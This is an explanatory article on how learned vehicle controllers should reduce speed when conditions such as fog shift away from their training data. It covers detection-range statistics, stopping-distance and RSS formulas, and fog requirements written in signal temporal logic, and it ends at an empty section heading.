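# How Learned Controllers Trade Task Performance for Safety When Conditions Change

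## Why a learned controller should slow down when conditions change

Suppose a company trains a car's driving software on recordings made in clear weather, and the car then enters fog. The software is a learned controller, a system whose driving, flying or steering decisions come wholly or partly from a model fitted to data. Some learned controllers turn camera images directly into steering and braking. Others work in stages, where a learned detector finds other road users, a second component predicts their movements and a third plans a path. In both designs, the car's decisions depend on a model whose training data contained no fog. A common proposal is to accept worse task performance until there is reason to rely on the model again. Task performance means how well the car does its job apart from safety, such as its speed, its journey time or the share of trips it completes.

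Engineers call the change from clear air to fog a distribution shift. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) gives the usual definition. Training data are pairs (x, y), such as a picture and the objects in it, drawn from a probability distribution P_train. In use, the pairs come from a distribution P_test. If the two distributions differ, a shift has occurred and the new data are out-of-distribution (OOD). Fog is mainly a "covariate" shift, in which the pictures change but the correct answer for a given picture does not. A drone with worn motors undergoes a "concept" shift, because the same command now produces a different motion.

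Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed, precise test for what makes data OOD. They propose judging it at the level of the whole system, by how a model's errors affect a vehicle whose decisions influence what it sees next. Missing a distant bird of an unfamiliar species has very little effect on a delivery drone, but missing a nearby tree could make it crash.

### Errors grow, and the output may not show it

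Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the right answers on the training data. Where there are no training data, the outputs have not been checked. They may still be right if what the model learned happens to carry over, so the drop in accuracy has to be measured, and it varies widely.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five object detectors only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them unchanged on fog, rain, snow and night. It scored them by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. Night lowered the average score by 50 to 63%, rain by 19 to 35%, snow by 16 to 24% and fog by 0 to 3%. However, fog lowered the score for detecting people by 9 to 13%. The test pictures came from a different collection than the training pictures,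 so these drops also reflect any other differences between the two collections.

Results for complete driving models vary just as much. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) added severe artificial fog to recorded drives and counted how often the planned path led to a collision. The rate rose from 1.61% to 5.38% for one model, ST-P3, and from 0.29% to 0.32% for another, UniAD. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) recounts earlier findings that driving models which did well on data like their training data could do far worse in a new town or in bad weather. The loss also depends on how far conditions are from the training data. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that learned to drive in a simulator by trial and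 reward. Most lost more performance as weather and lighting moved from an easy setting to a hard one, and two came close to total failure at the hard end.

A classifier's confidence doesn't necessarily fall when its inputs are unlike its training data. A classifier usually converts its raw scores into numbers that add up to one, using a function called softmax, and engineers treat the largest of these as its confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in a very common type of network, the ReLU network, this number can approach 100% as an input is scaled up. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input that is scaled up far enough enters a region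 that extends to infinity and stays there. Each score then changes at a constant rate, so the lead of the fastest-growing score keeps increasing, and softmax converts that lead into a confidence approaching 100%. The theorem requires unbounded inputs, but camera pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so it doesn't imply that a classifier will be overconfident in fog. It does show that the design of a ReLU network doesn't force confidence down as inputs become stranger.

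Measurements are mixed on whether a model's confidence stays reliable when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests a common safeguard on satellite-image models: discarding the least confident tenth of predictions. On clean data, this improves accuracy among the remaining predictions. As the damage to the images increased, the improvement shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models it turned negative. Mahin and colleagues found that the confidence of three YOLO detectors closely matched their actual hit rate in every kind of weather, while that of a fourth detector, DETR, was badly matched in clear weather and worse at night.

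The good result for YOLO doesn't account for the people it misses, because calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual correctness) covers only objects that the detector reports. One of the three models, YOLO11m, found 55% of the people in the clear pictures and 36% at night, yet its calibration error fell slightly, from 0.021 to 0.014. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner has no low-confidence detection to treat with caution.

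Models that answer written questions about a road scene can also give the same answer after the conditions change. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), adding fog to a picture changed a small model's answer in 17% of cases and a larger model's in 31%. Some questions presumably have the same answer in any weather, so the ideal figure is below 100%. But a controller that relied on answers unaffected by fog would get no signal from them to slow down.

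### Hard conditions and unfamiliar ones

Fog can cause trouble for two reasons. It removes information, since beyond some distance a pedestrian doesn't show up in the image at all, and no training can recover what is missing. Fog may also be absent from the training data. Either problem can occur without the other. Driving in fog is still hard for a car trained on thousands of hours of it, while an overturned carnival float on a sunny street is easy to see but unlike anything in almost any model's training data.

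The fog experiments seldom separate the two causes. In *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026), a camera-only driving policy succeeded on about half of its routes in heavy simulated fog. The same policy, without retraining, succeeded on 94 to 97% when thermal imaging was merged into the camera picture. The thermal signal restores information that the fog removed, but it may also make the picture look more like the training images. The experiment does not show which effect raised the success rate.

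The boundary of the training data also differs from that of the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which a system is designed to operate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a detector built for European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, while a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training pictures is inside the ODD, but the detector may still get it wrong. Fog thicker than the designers allowed for can take a car outside both the ODD and the training data.

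Statisticians similarly distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, separate noise inherent in the observations (aleatoric uncertainty) from uncertainty in the model (epistemic uncertainty), "which can be explained away given enough data". McAllister, Gal and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, treat model uncertainty as a measure of familiarity, or how close a new context is to earlier ones.

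The phrase "given enough data" needs a correction, which a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) provides. Suppose all the training examples come from situation 0, where the label is a coin toss, while in situation 1 the label equals a hidden bit J. Examples from situation 0 carry no information about J, so after a million of them the uncertainty about situation 1 is still one bit. A single example from situation 1 removes it. Similarly, driving another million kilometres in clear air may do nothing to prepare a car for fog. If a small share η of the data comes from the new situation, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/η.

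Both kinds of uncertainty are reasons for caution. Poor visibility lasts until the fog clears, but model uncertainty can end sooner if the car or its makers get the right information. That possibility is part of the reason to slow down.

### Why speed is the usual thing to give up

The remaining reasons to slow down are mechanical. The distance a vehicle covers before it reacts is proportional to its speed, so halving the speed halves that distance. Its braking distance on a given surface and the energy it brings to a collision both grow roughly with the square of speed, so halving the speed cuts each to about a quarter.

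A pedestrian's risk of death or serious injury rises steeply with impact speed. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, analysed 202 crashes. A pedestrian struck at 20 mph had a 1% chance of dying, compared with 19% at 35 mph and more than 80% at 50 mph. Reducing impact speed from 30 to 25 mph lowered the chance of serious injury from 50% to 32%. Speed also affects whether a crash happens. According to WHO's *Road traffic injuries*, every 1% rise in mean speed brings a 4% rise in fatal crash risk. These figures describe human drivers. The injury figures should also apply to automated cars, since they depend on the pedestrian's body and the car's bumper. The link between speed and the likelihood of a crash may not apply as closely, because it depends partly on who or what is driving.

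Slowing down also gives a controller more time to respond. McAllister and colleagues note that a car travelling at about 30 metres per second with a laser scanner that reaches about 100 metres can generally predict no more than 3.3 seconds ahead. At half the speed, the same range gives 6.7 seconds, in which the car can take twice as many pictures, move to get a better view or ask for help. A controller can choose these actions to reduce its uncertainty before it has to commit to a course of action.

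But extra pictures help only if they contain something new. Training pictures usually come shuffled from many trips, whereas on any one trip, as Sinha and colleagues point out, a car will probably meet a single kind of weather, so its errors are correlated. A detector that misses a person in a grey coat in one foggy frame is likely to miss them in the next, and doubling the number of frames may add little. The lower speed still shortens the stopping distance, so the car can detect the person from closer and stop in time.

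A system can also give up things other than speed. Chen, Yoon and Shao suggest in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* that a car in a highly novel situation could slow down, make more conservative decisions, or call a human operator. A car can also leave larger gaps, take a longer route that avoids the fog, wait for the fog to lift, or decline the trip. A household robot can leave an unfamiliar object alone. A drone can land or, in the words of Sinha and colleagues, continue "in a degraded state", though it must not land on a busy road. Several of these options need something that may not be available, such as a safe place to stop or a person who answers in time. Slowing down has the advantage that a controller can do it at once and by small amounts, and can speed up again later.

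### The trade, stated formally

Write π for a controller and J(π) for its task performance over a fixed mix of trips. Let E be the set of conditions that the designer considers possible, and let δ be the highest acceptable chance of harm, say per trip. The problem is then:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_e(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } e \in E.$$

Both parts are necessary. McAllister and colleagues observe that a vehicle optimised for collision safety alone would never move. The words "for every" are also needed, because a limit on the average can permit high risk in rare conditions. Suppose fog occurs on 1% of trips, the chance of harm is 5% in fog and 0.05% otherwise, and δ is 0.1%. The average over all trips is just under 0.1%, so the controller would meet a limit on the average even though its chance of harm in fog is fifty times δ. *Weather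 Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) raises the same difficulty for statistical guarantees. Weather persists for minutes, so a foggy trip is not a random draw from the data used to set the guarantee, and the guarantee loosens as the distribution of driving conditions moves away from that of the data.

Now let the designer widen E to a larger set E′, for instance by adding fog. Any controller that respects the limit throughout E′ also respects it throughout E. The controllers allowed under E′ are therefore a subset of those allowed under E, and the best member of a subset cannot outperform the best member of the whole:

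$$\max_{\pi \text{ safe on } E'} J(\pi) \ \le \ \max_{\pi \text{ safe on } E} J(\pi).$$

This step requires J to stay fixed. If J were an average over E, adding an easy condition could raise it without any controller getting better. Performance strictly falls whenever every best controller for E breaks the safety limit somewhere in E′. For example, suppose 90 km/h is acceptable in clear air but only 60 km/h is acceptable in fog. A controller that cannot tell the two apart must drive at 60 km/h everywhere, while one that can loses time only on the foggy stretches. Much of the performance lost to caution is therefore due to the controller not recognising the conditions.

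The formulation doesn't specify how large E should be. Sinha and colleagues say that this is often unclear and that people working on applications should address it. If E is too small, the limit doesn't cover the fog the car encounters. If E is too large, perhaps only a parked car can meet the limit, and even a parked car may not meet it in a live traffic lane.

The inequality means that protection against more conditions can reduce performance, not that every loss of performance adds protection. A car that crawls along a fast road may be hit from behind. A controller that misreads the lane edge will leave the road at 40 km/h as well as at 80, though less violently. Slowing for a harmless change, such as an unusual sunset, makes the trip longer and may not make it safer. Even in severe fog, the benefit depends on the model. By the measure Fang and colleagues used, UniAD planned hardly more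 collisions in fog than in clear air, so a lower speed could remove little extra risk.

A developer who accepts the formulation must first work out, from visibility and grip, a speed that keeps the chance of harm below δ. Someone must then write that speed, the conditions and the limit into a requirement that another person can check. The vehicle must detect when conditions have changed and respond by slowing down or handing control to a simpler system. Testers must check whether it slows when it should and keeps going when it can. Once it is in service, someone must monitor whether the conditions it meets on the road were included in E.

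## Calculating a safe speed from visibility and grip

A car should be able to stop within the stretch of clear road visible ahead. The highest speed at which it can do so depends mainly on how far ahead it can detect a hazard and how well its tyres grip the road.

### The stopping-distance rule

Stopping has two stages. During the reaction time t, the car continues at its speed v and covers a distance vt. Then it brakes. If the tyres can slow it at a rate of μg, friction removes its kinetic energy over a distance of v²/(2μg). The total is

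$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

Here d is the stopping distance in metres, v is in metres per second and t is in seconds. The friction coefficient μ is the ratio of the greatest grip force to the force pressing the tyres onto the road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The car's mass cancels out. Setting d equal to the distance the car can see and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

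$$v_{\max} = \mu g\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2d}{\mu g}} - t\right).$$

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the results for three sets of conditions are:

| Conditions | Sight distance | μ | Highest speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, dry road | 100 m | 0.7 | 122 km/h | 17 m | 83 m |
| Fog, wet road | 40 m | 0.4 | 57 km/h | 8 m | 32 m |
| Fog, icy road | 40 m | 0.1 | 30 km/h | 4 m | 36 m |

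*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) points out that a learned controller's reaction time includes the time its software takes to find and classify the hazard. If the software takes a second longer, the safe speed in the first case falls from 122 to 101 km/h. On the icy road it falls only from 30 to 27 km/h, because nearly all of the stopping distance there is braking distance.

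UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), appears to be based on a similar calculation. It sets a minimum detection range for each maximum speed, assuming braking at 5 m/s². The required range is 60 m at 80 km/h and 150 m at 130 km/h. From 80 km/h upwards, the required ranges are within about 2 m of the distances given by the stopping-distance rule with a half-second reaction time.

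The rule as written applies to a straight, level road. On a downhill slope of angle θ, the braking rate falls from μg to g(μ cos θ − sin θ). On ice with μ = 0.1, a 5° descent leaves only 0.12 m/s², so the car needs about 290 m to stop from 30 km/h, compared with 40 m on level ice. On a slope steeper than about 5.7°, it cannot stop. Bends also reduce braking, since grip used for turning is not available for slowing down.

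### The price of not knowing the grip

Published friction values vary widely. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* gives 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. Guo's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, uses 0.60 for a dry road, 0.40 for rain, 0.28 for snow and 0.18 for ice. A controller therefore can't accurately estimate how quickly it can stop if its only information about the road is that it is "wet or icy".

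Suppose a car's sensors have a range of 100 m and its estimate of μ is no more precise than 0.2 to 0.7. To be sure of stopping within that range, the car must plan for 0.2, which limits it to about 68 km/h. A 10 km journey then takes 8.8 minutes, compared with 4.9 minutes at 122 km/h, the limit for 0.7. If μ was actually 0.7, not knowing this added 3.9 minutes to the journey. Planning for 0.7 when μ is 0.2 is far worse, because the car then needs about 308 m to stop and would hit an obstacle 100 m away at roughly 103 km/h.

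Measuring the grip can recover the lost time. If μ is 0.7 on nine journeys out of ten and 0.2 on the tenth, a perfect sensor saves an average of 3.5 minutes per 10 km. Even a crude sensor helps. If it can establish only that μ is at least 0.4, the safe speed rises to 94 km/h and the journey takes 6.4 minutes, which is nearly two-thirds of the possible saving. (Where the speed limit is below 122 km/h, there is less to save.)

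Zhang, Sadek and Qiao (2026), in *Quantile-Physics Hybrid Framework for Safe-Speed Recommendation under Diverse Weather Conditions*, used measured grip in the stopping-distance rule. Every ten minutes, they calculated a maximum speed for freeways around Buffalo, New York, from a roadside weather station's grip and visibility readings, with an extra time gap for safety. Their recommended speed never exceeded the lowest of this maximum, the legal limit and a prediction of how fast most drivers would go. They tested how well they predicted drivers' speeds, but not whether the recommendations prevented crashes, and only 17 of the 2,827 ten-minute test periods had snow.

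A single station also cannot measure the grip under each car. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) note that an emergency stop depends on the road under the tyres at that moment. In snow, the car in front may brake on a cleared track while the car behind has its wheels slightly to one side, on ice. They suggest that a car could brake occasionally to test the grip. But a gentle test shows only that there is enough grip for gentle braking, and only on road the car has already covered. They therefore also recommend slowing before a bridge in near-freezing weather, without waiting for evidence of ice.

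A controller can also learn to handle grip without receiving a friction value. *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* (Stanford News) describes a neural network that researchers trained on earlier drives, including some on an icy track, and on 200,000 trajectories from a physics model. On a racetrack, the network performed about as well as a physics-based controller, but the researchers said it did poorly in conditions it had not encountered. A car that relied on it would therefore still need something else to make it slow down on an unfamiliar surface.

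### Detection range is a distribution

In the rule, d should be the distance at which the car's detector first detects a hazard, which can be much shorter than the distance at which a person could see it. This detection distance varies between encounters, even in constant weather, because clothing, glare, viewing angle and background all affect when a detector first detects a pedestrian.

Guo measured this range in a driving simulator by placing a red car at 5 m intervals, up to 120 m from a camera, in different kinds of weather and light. A detector trained on bad weather found the car at an average of 65 m in the simulated towns used for training and 54 m in new towns. A general-purpose detector without the weather training averaged 42 m. All three ranges were shortest on rainy or wet nights, at roughly 40 m, 35 m and 20 to 25 m respectively. These figures count a detection when the model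 was at least 25% confident. Requiring 50% confidence reduced the averages to 60, 51 and 36 m, so the measured range depends partly on how many false detections the developer chooses to tolerate.

Moderate daytime fog slightly increased the weather-trained detector's range and reduced the general-purpose detector's range. Guo suggests that light fog may have made the car stand out from its background. The longer range may be specific to the simulator, so it would be unwise to raise a real car's speed because of it.

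If the controller used the average range, the car would be going too fast to stop in roughly half of its encounters. A better choice is a speed at which late detection is rare. Writing D for the detection distance and d(v) for the stopping distance at speed v, the condition is

$$P\big(D < d(v)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

The acceptable chance ε depends on how often hazards occur. Suppose a trip has a 1 in 50 chance of meeting an obstacle that requires a full stop, and the designer accepts harm on 1 trip in 1,000. If every late detection leads to harm, ε must be no more than 5%.

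In Guo's figures, the safe speed depends heavily on whether it is calculated from the average detection distance or from the low end. The detection distance had a variance of roughly 100 m² in familiar towns and 200 m² in new ones, or standard deviations of about 10 and 14 m. On a wet road with μ = 0.4, the average distances allow 75 km/h in familiar towns and 67 km/h in new ones. If the distances follow a normal distribution, as Guo assumes when training a speed controller, then in 95% of encounters the detection distance is at least 49 m in familiar towns and 31 m in new ones. Those distances allow only 64 and 49 km/h. Unfamiliar streets therefore lower the safe speed by about 7 km/h when it is calculated from the average and by about 14 km/h when it is calculated from the low end. The normal distribution is used here for convenience, and a developer would need to measure the short detections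 directly.

By contrast, UNECE's regulation requires the manufacturer to declare a single detection range. Its example of a self-check is to confirm that the system has detected at least one object at that distance or further since the vehicle started. One such detection is weak evidence about the system's shortest detection distances. The regulation also requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range and braking ability.

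### Following a moving vehicle

A car that treated the vehicle in front as a stationary obstacle would leave very large gaps. The vehicle in front also needs some distance to stop, and the car behind can take credit for it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, do this in a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Their minimum gap is

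$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{brake,min}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{brake,max}}}\right]_+ .$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a_acc throughout that time and then brakes at only a_brake,min, while the front car brakes at up to a_brake,max. The symbol [ ]₊ replaces a negative result with zero. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula becomes the stopping-distance rule, with a_brake,min = μg. *Hermes Seal* (2026) uses this form to calculate that a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph, with a one-second reaction time and μ = 0.75, needs 25.6 m to stop.

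Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. If the rear car can brake at 0.6g or more and the front car at no more than 1g, the gap is 40.5 m. If the front car might stop almost instantly, the gap grows to 72.4 m. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05g, the gap reaches 727 m. Few people would accept a 727 m gap on a dry summer road, so Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions into narrow ranges and calculating a separate worst case for each.

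*VLM-CASE* (2026) instead varies the gap continuously. It limits the assumed braking to what the reported road surface allows and adds a margin for poor visibility. This margin is small when the loss of visibility is moderate and close to its maximum when the loss is severe.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which starts at a safe distance, and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small, will not hit the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proves the absence of collisions for the same-lane rule, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less strongly than the front car. Koopman and colleagues show that the formula for the minimum gap can fail otherwise, because it compares only where the cars stop. For example, if the response time is ignored, a rear car braking at 9 m/s² from 30 m/s and a front car braking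 at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s both need 50 m to stop, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. Yet the rear car gains 10 m on the front car in the first two seconds, so it would hit the front car if the gap were less than 10 m. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation to cover such cases.

### Oncoming traffic and hidden areas

When two vehicles approach each other in one lane, the road between them must be long enough for both to stop. The RSS formula for this case adds the two stopping distances, and allows the vehicle travelling in the correct direction to brake more gently. On a narrow road with 100 m of visibility, two similar cars each have about 50 m to stop. With μ = 0.7 and no acceleration during the reaction time, each can travel at 83 km/h at most, compared with 122 km/h when the only possible obstacle is stationary.

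Hidden areas are harder to handle because someone could emerge from one only a few metres ahead of the car. If a child might step out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead, the stopping-distance rule allows about 32 km/h on a dry road. The permitted speed falls to zero as the car reaches the van. Koopman and colleagues observe that treating every parked car as if it hid a child would cause permanent gridlock.

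Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with this by limiting what the car must expect. They require it to allow for a road user in any place it can't see, but let it assume that the road user will not exceed a "reasonable" speed, which they want regulators to help set. The car may also assume that the vehicle in front has kept a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If that vehicle swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary lorry, the car behind may not have room to stop. This assumption seems especially doubtful in fog, when several drivers may be following too closely.

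Better information can make some of this caution unnecessary. *High-level Decision Making under Safety Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2024) extends RSS to more kinds of intersection and tracks hidden stretches of road over time, which allows looser safety limits. Koopman and colleagues would vary the assumed risk with the setting, so that a car slows sharply when a ball rolls into the street and less on an empty street at night.

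### Where the rule stops applying

The stopping-distance rule helps only if the car recognises the hazard. If a detector never reports an overturned lorry, its detection range for that lorry is zero. If it misses 2% of such hazards altogether, no speed above zero can reduce the chance of late detection to 1%. Developers can add a second, independent kind of sensor, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend. This helps to the extent that the two sensors miss different hazards, but fog or heavy rain may impair both.

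The rule also treats a stopped car as safe, even in a live traffic lane. Under RSS, a car that hit it from behind would be responsible for the crash, but the people in the stopped car could still be hurt. Sometimes the road surface itself is the danger, as in the flooded-road case discussed later, where a lower speed was not enough.

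## Writing the requirement

The stopping-distance rule gives a speed, but a tester needs more than that to decide whether a car has behaved acceptably. An instruction such as "drive carefully in unfamiliar conditions" leaves open which conditions count, how soon the car must respond and how much it must slow down, so two testers could watch the same drive and disagree about whether the car passed. A requirement they can check needs a measurable trigger, a response, a time limit, a condition for returning to normal and a next step in case slowing down is not enough. It also needs a minimum level of task performance, so that a car cannot pass by staying parked.

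### The conditions a car is built for

SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions a driving system is built for. It also defines the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that the vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. ISO 34503, from the International Organization for Standardization, divides a written ODD into three branches: scenery, such as road type; the environment, such as rain and light; and dynamic elements, such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed.

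Since speed can be part of the ODD, a manufacturer can allow moderate fog at 71 km/h and exclude it at 122 km/h. A car that slows to stay within those limits is in a degraded mode, meaning that it continues with reduced speed or functions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera cannot see far enough through fog. One of its remedies is to restrict what the system does.

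*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the lane-keeping regulation that sets minimum detection ranges, includes a degraded mode in its definitions. The manufacturer declares a "specified maximum speed" for optimum conditions, and the car then selects a "maximum operational speed" to suit its sensors and the current weather.

An ODD is harder to write for a learned component. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions of use. Limits on weather or position also don't always correspond to limits on how the camera images look. A trigger of "100 m of visibility at the nearest weather station" is therefore a different requirement from "100 m of detection range". The second is the better trigger because the stopping-distance rule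 depends on detection range.

### A fog requirement in words

Take a car whose detectors reach 150 m in clear air and which cruises at 33.8 m/s (122 km/h). From that speed it can stop within 100 m on a dry road. Suppose that inside the fog the road is wet (μ = 0.4) and the car can still detect hazards at 60 m. It can then stop in time from 19.8 m/s (71 km/h). A requirement using these figures might be:

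| Part | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Respond whenever its estimated detection range falls below 100 m |
| Response | Slow to 19.8 m/s or less |
| Time allowed | Reach that speed within 8 s |
| Return to normal | Stay at or below 19.8 m/s until the range has been above 120 m for 30 s |
| Next step | If the range stays below 60 m for 10 s, reach a minimal risk condition within 60 s of the drop |
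| Floor | If the range stays above 60 m for 20 s and no traffic or obstacle calls for a lower speed, reach at least 15 m/s during that time |

The estimated range should be the low end of the distribution, for the reasons given earlier. The 8 s include 0.5 s for reaction, 7 s of gentle braking at 2 m/s², and a margin of 0.5 s.

The car slows at 100 m but speeds up again only at 120 m. With one threshold for both, a car in patchy fog whose range wandered between 95 and 105 m would keep braking and accelerating, and the cars behind it would have to do the same. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and it should be wider than the ordinary fluctuation in the estimate. The 30 s wait adds further protection and delays the car by only about 12 s compared with its normal speed, because it still covers nearly 600 m in that time at 19.8 m/s. UN Regulation No. 157 is much stricter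 about resuming after a car has brought itself to a stop because its driver did not take over. The driver must then restart the engine before reactivating the system.

### The same requirement in temporal logic

Words such as "until" and "within" leave room for argument. Temporal logic replaces them with symbols that have one meaning each, so that a program can check a recorded drive. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced a version for measured quantities, signal temporal logic, in 2004. Writing r for the estimated range in metres and v for the speed in metres per second, a first attempt is:

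$$\square\big(r<100 \;\rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,8]}\,(v\le 19.8)\big)$$

The box □ means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond ◇ with the subscript [0,8] means "at some moment in the next 8 seconds". The formula therefore means that at every moment, if the range is below 100 m, then at some moment in the next 8 seconds the speed is 19.8 m/s or less.

Writing it out exposes a loophole. A car could touch 19.8 m/s for an instant and accelerate again while still in the fog. Closing the loophole takes two more symbols:

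$$\square\Big(r<100 \;\rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,8]}\big[(v\le 19.8)\;\mathcal{W}\;\mathsf{H}_{[0,30]}(r>120)\big]\Big)$$

The expression A 𝒲 B means that A holds until B becomes true, or for ever if B never does. H with the subscript [0,30] means "throughout the past 30 seconds". It has to refer to the past because a forward-looking box would allow the car to speed up at the start of the 30 clear seconds, before anyone could know that they would stay clear.

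The remaining two parts are:

$$\square\big(\square_{[0,10]}(r<60)\;\rightarrow\;\Diamond_{[0,60]}\,m\big)$$

$$\square\big(\square_{[0,20]}(r>60 \wedge f)\;\rightarrow\;\Diamond_{[0,20]}(v\ge 15)\big)$$

Here m means that the car is in a minimal risk condition, f means that no traffic or obstacle requires a lower speed, and ∧ means "and". Signal temporal logic shows whether a requirement is met and by what margin. A car that should slow to 19.8 m/s but slows only to 21 m/s misses by 1.2 m/s, and a developer can use this margin to compare two versions of the software.

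### Checking the requirement against the physics

An unambiguous formula can still permit a crash. Slowing from 33.8 to 19.8 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 7 s and about 190 m. That may be acceptable in fog that thickens slowly, but a fog bank can have a sharp edge. Suppose the car detects the bank only on entering it, and a lorry is standing 60 m ahead. Even if the car starts braking after half a second, as hard as the wet road allows, it hits the lorry at about 102 km/h. It has not broken the fog requirement, because the 8 s allowed have not run out.

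The car must therefore detect the fog before entering it, or brake harder. Gentle braking has to begin about 205 m before the edge, counting the reaction time, but this car detects objects at only 150 m. A fog bank is large and might be detectable from further away, and a weather service or another vehicle could send a warning. If the car detects the bank 100 m ahead, it needs to brake at 4.5 m/s². A dry road permits that, but a wet one with μ = 0.4 doesn't, and UN Regulation No. 157 classes anything above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Hard braking also makes a collision from behind more likely. A designer can add a rule with no time allowance, □(r ≤ 60 → v ≤ 19.8), which makes early warning of fog part of the requirement.

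A car whose next step is to hand control to a human driver needs still more room. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the car asks the driver to take over and must normally wait at least 10 s before it starts braking to a stop by itself, at no more than about 4 m/s². From 33.8 m/s, it travels about 480 m between the request and standstill if it keeps its speed while it waits. If an event is known in advance, the car must make the request early enough to stop before reaching it. For unplanned events, which the regulation says include bad weather, the car need only make the request when it detects the event. The car may slow down while it waits, and it clearly should in fog.

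The floor also has to be achievable at a safe speed. On an icy road with μ = 0.1 and 60 m of range, the highest safe speed is 10.4 m/s, so no controller could stay safe and reach 15 m/s. Setting the floor at three-quarters of the speed the stopping-distance rule allows removes the contradiction. The floor must also exempt a car that has already reached a minimal risk condition, because UN Regulation No. 157 forbids such a car from moving off again without manual input.

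### Conditions nobody listed

Because the trigger is detection range and not fog, it also covers smoke, spray and a dirty lens, provided that the range estimate falls when they appear. It doesn't cover the overturned carnival float, which is in plain view and may well be inside the ODD. No list of triggers can include a condition that nobody thought of. The trigger then has to be the system's own uncertainty, a score u that should rise when the model's output becomes unreliable:

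$$\square\big(u>\tau \;\rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,8]}\,(v\le v_u)\big)$$

Here τ is the threshold and v_u is the reduced speed. This formula is much weaker than the similar-looking fog requirement, because an if-then statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. A controller that is confidently wrong about the float never raises u above τ, so it drives into the float at full speed without breaking the requirement. A tester can check r by putting a target on a track and measuring the distance at which the car detects it, but no instrument measures u independently, and a score of 0.8 from one manufacturer may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

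The requirement must therefore also cover the score. It could demand that u exceed τ in at least 95% of the test situations where the controller would make a dangerous error, and in no more than 1% of ordinary driving. The first figure limits missed changes and the second limits false alarms. The tester should choose the situations and keep them from the developer, so that they are unlisted at least for the developer. Even then, a good result covers only the kinds of surprise the tester could imagine.

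The definition of a dangerous error matters too. Dario and colleagues separate three things a monitor might look for: conditions outside the ODD, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs on which the model performs unacceptably. The safety requirement concerns the third, and unfamiliarity is only a proxy for it, because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs and fail on some familiar ones. A car that slows for every unfamiliar input will therefore sometimes slow unnecessarily and sometimes fail to slow when it should.

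The reduced speed v_u is also difficult to set. In fog, the stopping-distance rule turns a range into a speed, but no such rule exists for an uncertainty score. A designer could require the vehicle to slow by a fixed fraction, say a third, leave a larger gap to the vehicle in front, and stop in a safe place if the score stays high.

### What regulators ask for

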